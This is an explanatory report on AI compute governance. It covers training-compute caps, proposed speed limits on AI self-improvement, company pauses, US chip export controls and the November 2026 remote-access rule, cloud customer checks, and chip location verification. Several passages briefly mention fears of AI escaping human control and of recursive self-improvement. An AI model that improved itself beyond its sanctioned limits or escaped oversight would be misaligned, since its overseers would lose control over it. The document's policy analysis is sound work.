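The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times the cap, so developers could no longer train such a model from scratch. An undeclared cluster at the limit of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, assuming each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. To break the cap in secret, a developer would have to hide a much larger cluster, or many small ones working together. Inspectors would also have to deal with many clusters that only run finished models.

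With so low a cap, the world would give up most further progress from larger models, including useful advances in medicine and science. Such a cap makes sense mainly to people who think that superintelligence would probably be fatal and that nobody can predict which training run will produce it. Someone who expects dangers to appear gradually would have reason to prefer a higher cap, or licences that depend on test results.

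### Limits on speed

The leaders of AI companies want to keep building larger models, but more slowly. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the industry had an accelerator but no brake pedal (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*). An open letter in July was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a September essay nearly the same title. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

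In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He proposes that Congress pass a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before commercial release, and a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. His proposal resembles Anderljung and colleagues' licences, though he seems to give the regulator a veto only over release.

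The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models. After finishing a frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to improve the next one. Because the wait would apply to every new model, a 60-day rule would allow at most about six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day rule about four. Developers could keep using the older model for research during the wait. The rule would therefore have little effect at today's pace, but would start to slow development if AI systems shortened each round to weeks.

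On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, saying in *People must remain in control of the future* that such limits are necessary for people to keep control over their own future. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each successive threshold of ability. According to Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI worries more about how much smarter than people it should become.

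### When a company pauses itself

Both companies have also slowed some of their own work. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, held back the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that no safety incident prompted the postponement, and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems.

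These pauses probably reduced some risks, but they are hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which training begins. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where false statements carry legal risks. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. It kept smaller research projects going and released two updated models on 9 November.

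Anthropic has let the testing organisation METR assess its models and practices, which might eventually provide some outside confirmation. But METR could not stop Anthropic from starting early. Under an enforceable cap, someone other than the developer sets the limit, checks it and decides when to lift it, and a company that ignores it faces a penalty. The pauses so far meet none of these conditions.

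A company's pause does not bind its rivals. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge. In September Altman discussed a pause coordinated with other developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult, and competition law may complicate it further. Amodei concludes that only a law can ensure that most companies comply.

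A national law would solve this problem among American companies but not abroad. A treaty would bind only the states that joined. Its members could pressure the others by withholding advanced chips, but only if the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part.

### Could officials judge a model?

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". Taken literally, the remark proves little, because Congress sets up agencies that hire experts for technical work such as testing medicines and inspecting aircraft.

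An agency might struggle to hire enough technical experts, and it is unclear what they would do with doubtful results. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators with too little expertise can come to depend on the industry they supervise. They recommend independent advice and a waiting period before former officials may work for a company they regulated. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's plan deals at length with controlling AI but not with controlling the officials who could switch it off. Rights of appeal, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act, would partly address this, though a court would probably need the same technical knowledge as the agency.

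While tests remain immature, many results will be unclear, and lawmakers have to decide whether the developer or the government bears the burden of proof. A licence places it on the developer, who must wait until the authority is satisfied, so some harmless models will be late or never appear. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the government to find an imminent catastrophic risk before it can act, so it may act too late. The choice depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether anyone could reverse it. The government can wait for evidence about a hosted model that gives poor legal advice, but a licence is easier to justify for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

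Caps and waiting periods avoid much of this difficulty, but they treat a safe model exactly like a dangerous one.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap just as they weaken a fixed threshold. If they halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after ten years a developer under MIRI's cap could achieve what would now take about 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction would be much harder to enforce than the cap, because a few people can do such research with little equipment.

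The alternative is to lower the cap as methods improve. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution. Requiring approval protects developers from sudden changes, but it could easily take longer than a generation of models lasts. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead have officials update its definitions every year.

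OpenAI's proposal would measure ability more directly. It favours basing its thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is lower for better models. If *L* is the model's average loss per token, then *perplexity = e*ᴸ. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Efficiency gains would not undermine such a threshold, because it would apply regardless of how much computing a model needed to reach it.

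But perplexity depends on the text used for the test and on how the software splits it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. And a developer can only guess its model's perplexity before training. A licensing law could therefore adapt Heim and Koessler's two steps, basing the need for a training licence on the number of operations and permission to release a model on the model's ability.

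### Helping a rival abroad

If only the United States slows down, Chinese developers may catch up. Amodei, who takes this risk seriously, estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead, so a country could impose only a few such delays before losing it.

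How much of its lead a developer loses to a delay depends on how it uses the time. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a developer that trains faster without improving its security also helps its rival, and spending a few weeks on security could preserve more of the lead than the delay loses. This argument is weaker for a long pause or a low permanent cap, because the lead would disappear however good the security was.

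Khanna replies that China has its own reasons to fear AI that escapes control, and he wants both countries to ban self-improving AI under a treaty with verification and monitoring of the leading laboratories, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. The two governments have agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, but that is still far from agreeing to inspections. A treaty would also need a reliable way to detect large training runs, or each side would suspect the other of cheating.

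### Limits in American law

An American agency can require a licence only if a statute allows it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Requiring permission for the country's largest training runs would very probably be such a decision, so an administration that relied on an old, general law would risk losing in court. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

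A new statute could still conflict with the First Amendment. In the 1990s, federal courts considered whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption software, and several judges treated source code as protected speech. Developers might claim the same protection for model weights. No court has settled whether weights, which are long lists of numbers that people run but do not read, count as speech. A licence to publish weights would be most vulnerable to this challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. A limit on training looks more like industrial regulation, and a shutdown order for a system that has already caused deaths would probably be easier still to defend.

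## Who may buy advanced chips or rent computing power?

Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, though it does not require one to train an AI model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decides on these licences. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them in other countries, and BIS did not issue a rule aimed at such rentals until November 2026.

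### How BIS measures a chip

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls, which covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it reached limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. BIS normally refused licences for China.

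BIS now calls its measure of calculating speed total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = 2 × M × b*

*M* is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations in the formula. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but they are half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

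The 2022 limits were 4,800 on this scale and 600 gigabytes of data exchanged per second. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of the previous generation, reached both. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second, and later with the H800, a version of the H100 with similarly reduced data exchange. Slow connections hinder training because thousands of chips must constantly share results, but skilled engineers can partly work around this limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

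According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS dropped the test of connection speed in October 2023 and introduced one of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip fell under the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling many small chips. For example, a chip of 250 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 6.4 and needs a licence, even though it would take ten of them to match one H100. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale through third countries.

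Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rule, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, low enough to escape the new limits. It was slow for training, but its fast memory made it good at inference, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read the model's weights. TPP does not measure memory speed, so controls based on it restrict training more effectively than inference.

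### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, also controlled the weights of some AI models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares these controls to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War.

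The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have practically as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could have none. Countries in the middle tier, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's quota by promising to protect the chips in line with US security interests.

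A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company in a middle-tier country could apply for a special status that let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could get a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

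Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and partner countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls on China stayed in force. BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so it remained law for eighteen months, though companies knew they could ignore it. Its quotas would have limited how many chips Malaysia or Thailand could install, and therefore how many a Chinese company could rent there.

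### Permission to sell to China

The Trump administration was stricter on sales to China at first. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, but it reversed that decision in July. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would now judge licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed on their merits, rather than presume refusal. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*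 (2026) confirms that BIS still presumes it will refuse direct sales of faster chips.

The Federal Register sets out the policy's conditions. For each product, an exporter may ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. The exports must not use factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers, so that it does not rent the chips to someone on a US blacklist.

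Chinese companies may not buy a chip even if the United States licenses its sale. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to create demand for Chinese chips. How much computing power China gets from American chipmakers therefore depends on both governments, each of which has changed its policy.

### Why renting escaped the controls

An export control normally applies when someone ships an item or sends software or technical information abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imports 5,000 H100s and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The developer sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets back a trained model, but the chips never leave Malaysia. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the supplier shipped nothing to the user.

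The October 2023 rule forbade exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But BIS did not say whether chips that a Chinese company rented were "for" it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of these chips probably went on to China illegally, but companies had little reason to take that risk if they could rent out the same computing power in apparent compliance with the law.

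In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers therefore had to look more closely at such customers, but ordinary commercial training still seemed to be allowed.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or one of about twenty other places under US arms embargoes. The rule therefore also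 covers Chinese companies that rent through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule also applies to some customers with no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it covers computing power rented by a company that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre may not know that its customer does this, since software firms do not usually tell their cloud suppliers who buys their products.

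In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. An honest data centre with poor records may therefore find it hard to buy chips.

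The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline could face restrictions on future chip purchases.

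BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises firms that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls the reinterpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

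A data centre must now pass both tests. If it has 600 H100s and rents 400 to a Chinese company, the rented chips total well below 12 million TPP, but they make up more than half of its capacity. If it has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to Chinese companies, the rented chips make up only 10% of its capacity, but they total 15.8 million TPP. In either case, the supplier would need a licence to export the chips to the data centre.

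An exception covers recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows its users. It applies only if the system does nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so the exception relies on the data centre to know what its customer is running.

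### Licences for five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be passed on illegally. It will judge each application individually, partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for transactions between companies that the US government has already approved.

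Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need a licence in the five countries, but their suppliers must report all shipments to BIS monthly. The reports name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). Over time, they should give BIS a fairly complete inventory of the chips that American cloud companies hold there. The licence exemption also gives those companies an advantage, since Microsoft can expand a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a decision, while a Malaysian competitor cannot.

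*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States could also restrict imports from it or add licence requirements. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese firms to have their own chip designs made at foreign factories.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not translate the threshold into numbers of chips. National Law Review's figures for individual chips give these totals:

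| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Under the hardware method for estimating training compute, a developer running 758 H100s for 90 days without interruption, using 16-bit numbers at 40% of the chips' top speed, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (758 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). That is less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same chips would take about 386 days to reach. They would take more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

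These figures assume that one developer uses all the chips for a single training run. At 30% of top speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 17 months. Training with 8-bit numbers could at best double the speed, cutting the time to just over six months. The choice of chip matters little because the rule limits total TPP. A data centre with B200s would reach the limit with fewer chips but have roughly the same computing power.

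The threshold would therefore stop a developer that rented from a single data centre from training the largest models, but not from training a very capable one. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 758 H100s could repeat that run in a little over four months. They could also run about 20 copies of a frontier model, if each copy needed three dozen chips.

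WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year without a licence. But it applies per data centre, not per Chinese customer, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies without any of them reaching the limit. BIS tried to prevent this by adding together "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one. All ten would probably count as linked if the developer connected them for one training run, though none of the operators might realise it. They would probably not count as linked if the developer used each site for a separate experiment or to answer users' questions.

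The rule's largest gap is inside the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule covers only exported chips and those already abroad. A Chinese company therefore does not need a licence under it to rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, though other laws, such as sanctions on particular companies, may still block the rental.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Two years before the November rule, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued that these companies could help governments regulate AI developers in four ways.

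Cloud companies could secure their infrastructure so that thieves cannot steal a customer's model. They could also keep records of who their large customers are and how much computing power they use. They could verify customers' claims, for instance by comparing a developer's reported training compute with its billed hours, and enforce a rule by refusing service to a customer that broke it. Heim and colleagues think a cloud company can usually tell large-scale training from inference using the technical records it already keeps. A customer could make this harder by disguising its work.

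In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim had already proposed a way to handle the record-keeping. They borrowed the idea from banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Under their know-your-customer scheme, a cloud company would check the identity of any customer that rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. It would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would adjust the threshold as technology changed. The checks would start only at a very large scale, so they would have little effect on smaller customers.

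Egan and Heim saw an advantage in controlling rented computing power rather than chip sales. Once a company has bought a chip, the seller can rarely take it back, but a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut it off at any time. By this reasoning, renting chips to Chinese companies in Malaysia is safer for the United States than selling them the chips. A government could allow small or harmless uses and stop only the dangerous ones. That works only if the cloud company cooperates and the customer cannot move to another cloud company.

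The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The rule would have covered the Chinese company renting in Virginia, because it applied to services that American firms provide from anywhere. The department had not made the rule final by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the rule partly relied.

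The November 2026 rule adopts only part of these ideas. It requires data centres to check their customers, but imposes this requirement mostly through the chip supplier, which must obtain the results and be able to show them to BIS. The supplier can stop delivering chips but cannot see what the data centre's customers do. The rule requires no regular reports on those customers, except on recommender systems. Egan and Heim's scheme would have given the government advance notice of large training runs, whereas BIS may learn of a forbidden one only after an investigation.

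Customer checks have weaknesses under any of these schemes. A shell company can hide its real owner, a problem banks also face, and a data centre that sells through a reseller may not know who the user is. Developers that own their data centres have no supplier to check them. A cloud company loses money each time it turns away a large customer, so a government has to inspect its checks or penalise it heavily when those checks fail.

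### Disputed legal authority

BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that the Act covers every part of the November rule, because Congress wrote the Act to control the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that cloud services fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access through cloud services, which suggests that officials thought they needed a new law. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it too.

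BIS can reply that its rule still controls chips. A supplier needs a licence to export them, and an operator needs one to change their use. This argument is convincing for a new shipment, since BIS has long forbidden exports for certain uses, such as building missiles. It is weaker for a data centre in Thailand whose chips arrived two years ago and have not moved. To regulate that data centre, BIS has to treat signing a contract with a Chinese customer as a transfer of the chips.

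A court challenge would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a company would have to argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Few companies want to sue an agency whose licences they need. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still change it.

Who wrote the rule may affect how it is enforced. BIS has to investigate data centres around the world under the rule, but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." VOA reports that the Treasury and Commerce departments had disagreed for months over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The Treasury wanted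 to put the company on a trade blacklist, but Commerce controlled the decision.

### Have the controls worked?

Smuggling is the most direct evidence of failure, but it is hard to measure. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would be about 185 times the new rental threshold. The range is wide because little is known about the trade, and the estimate relies partly on news reports and Chinese sellers' advertisements.

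Court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A case proves that smuggling happens, but not how much goes undetected. The same is true of the Nvidia B300 chips found in a data centre used by China Telecom, a discovery that Tom's Hardware mentions without much detail.

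Chinese developers have themselves described shortages of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

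Executives have reasons to complain about a shortage, because doing so makes their results look more impressive and may win them government support. DeepSeek's admission is more credible, since it drew attention to a weakness in the company's own product. These statements don't prove that US controls caused the shortage, because American developers also compete for scarce chips and have more money to spend. But DeepSeek's founder specifically blamed the controls, and a ban on the best chips probably made some difference.

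DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence about the controls than it first seems. V3 alarmed many Americans because it performed nearly as well as the leading US models of late 2024. But the company trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rule and could sell legally until October 2023. V3 shows that the first controls were too weak and that good engineers can do a lot with limited hardware, but not what would have happened if the 2023 limits had applied from the start.

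China can also get around the controls by making its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had also unknowingly made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, after Huawei ordered the dies through other companies. The November rule's new limits on chip factories are meant to prevent such orders.

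Critics argue that the controls speed up China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. SMIC's recent growth fits this argument, though its sales include many older chips. But the Chinese government was spending heavily on chipmaking well before 2022, and its own advice against buying the H20 also created demand for Chinese chips. The United States has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules, because their makers probably relied on US technology.

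The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, without stopping them from building models close to the frontier. Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead is consistent with this, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The November rule could make a bigger difference than the earlier ones if Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips. However, data centres that already serve them have until February to obtain licences, which BIS may grant.

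### Slowing a rival and reducing risk

Chip controls are meant to keep China's military and AI developers behind those of the United States. They succeed if China falls further behind, even if American developers take more risks than before. But people who worry that AI will escape human control, or that terrorists will use it to build weapons, want fewer dangerous models anywhere.

The conditions on H200 exports protect the supply of chips to American customers, so if BIS refuses a licence, the chips will probably go to another buyer, quite possibly an American developer. The world's total computing power hardly changes. The controls therefore reduce the risk of accidents only if the developers that get the chips are more careful than those that do not, or if fewer leading developers are easier to supervise.

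Amodei connects the two aims by arguing that a lead over China gives American companies time to slow down and improve their safeguards. But export controls don't require them to do so. Without a speed limit or licences at home, a developer can use the whole lead to build its next model sooner.

The two aims can also conflict. If both governments wanted to limit dangerous training runs, they would have to trust each other enough to exchange information and perhaps accept inspections. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the November rule by accusing the United States of violating understandings between the two countries, and promised "necessary measures". But the controls might give China a reason to negotiate if the United States were willing to relax them in exchange for limits on training. So far, the United States has relaxed them mainly for commercial reasons.

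Customer checks could serve either aim, depending on whom they cover. Egan and Heim's scheme would base checks on the amount of computing power used, so a cloud company could report an unusually large training run whoever the customer was. The November rule bases them on the customer's nationality, so a foreign data centre needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese university but could rent 80,000 to an American start-up without asking what they were for.

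## Can limits on computing be verified, or enforced by the chips themselves?

Governments cannot enforce a training cap or an export ban unless they can detect violations. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. To verify a company's report, an inspector would have to establish where its chips are, how much they have computed, and whether that computing was a large training run.

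### Timing a chip's reply

The most developed way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server.

A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server one millisecond after the server sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 100 kilometres by fibre. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

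A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. This matters most near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it isn't across the border.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the method's network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports successful demonstrations with Nvidia's H100. But the method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, and a chip without an internet connection cannot reply. The method also shows only where a chip is, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if a Chinese company was renting it.

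### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. The original text would have given the commerce secretary 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on covered chips, but it left the method open (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

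Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it had not yet come to a final vote. Either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventories would satisfy the current version.

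Nvidia has changed its position. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and an industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. By December, Nvidia had built optional software that could roughly locate chips by timing their replies, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. It planned to offer this first for its newest chips, which have better security features.

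On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses.

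Three days later Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export rules and blamed a supply chain in which chips pass from one customer to the next (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, after it could not inspect some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

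Nvidia's new requirement would probably miss much of this trade because it covers established cloud businesses, and smugglers usually work through shell companies. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally. The smugglers then relabel them and send them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Fleet Intelligence runs on just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 alone. A location check built into every exported chip would cover more chips than software that only selected customers install.

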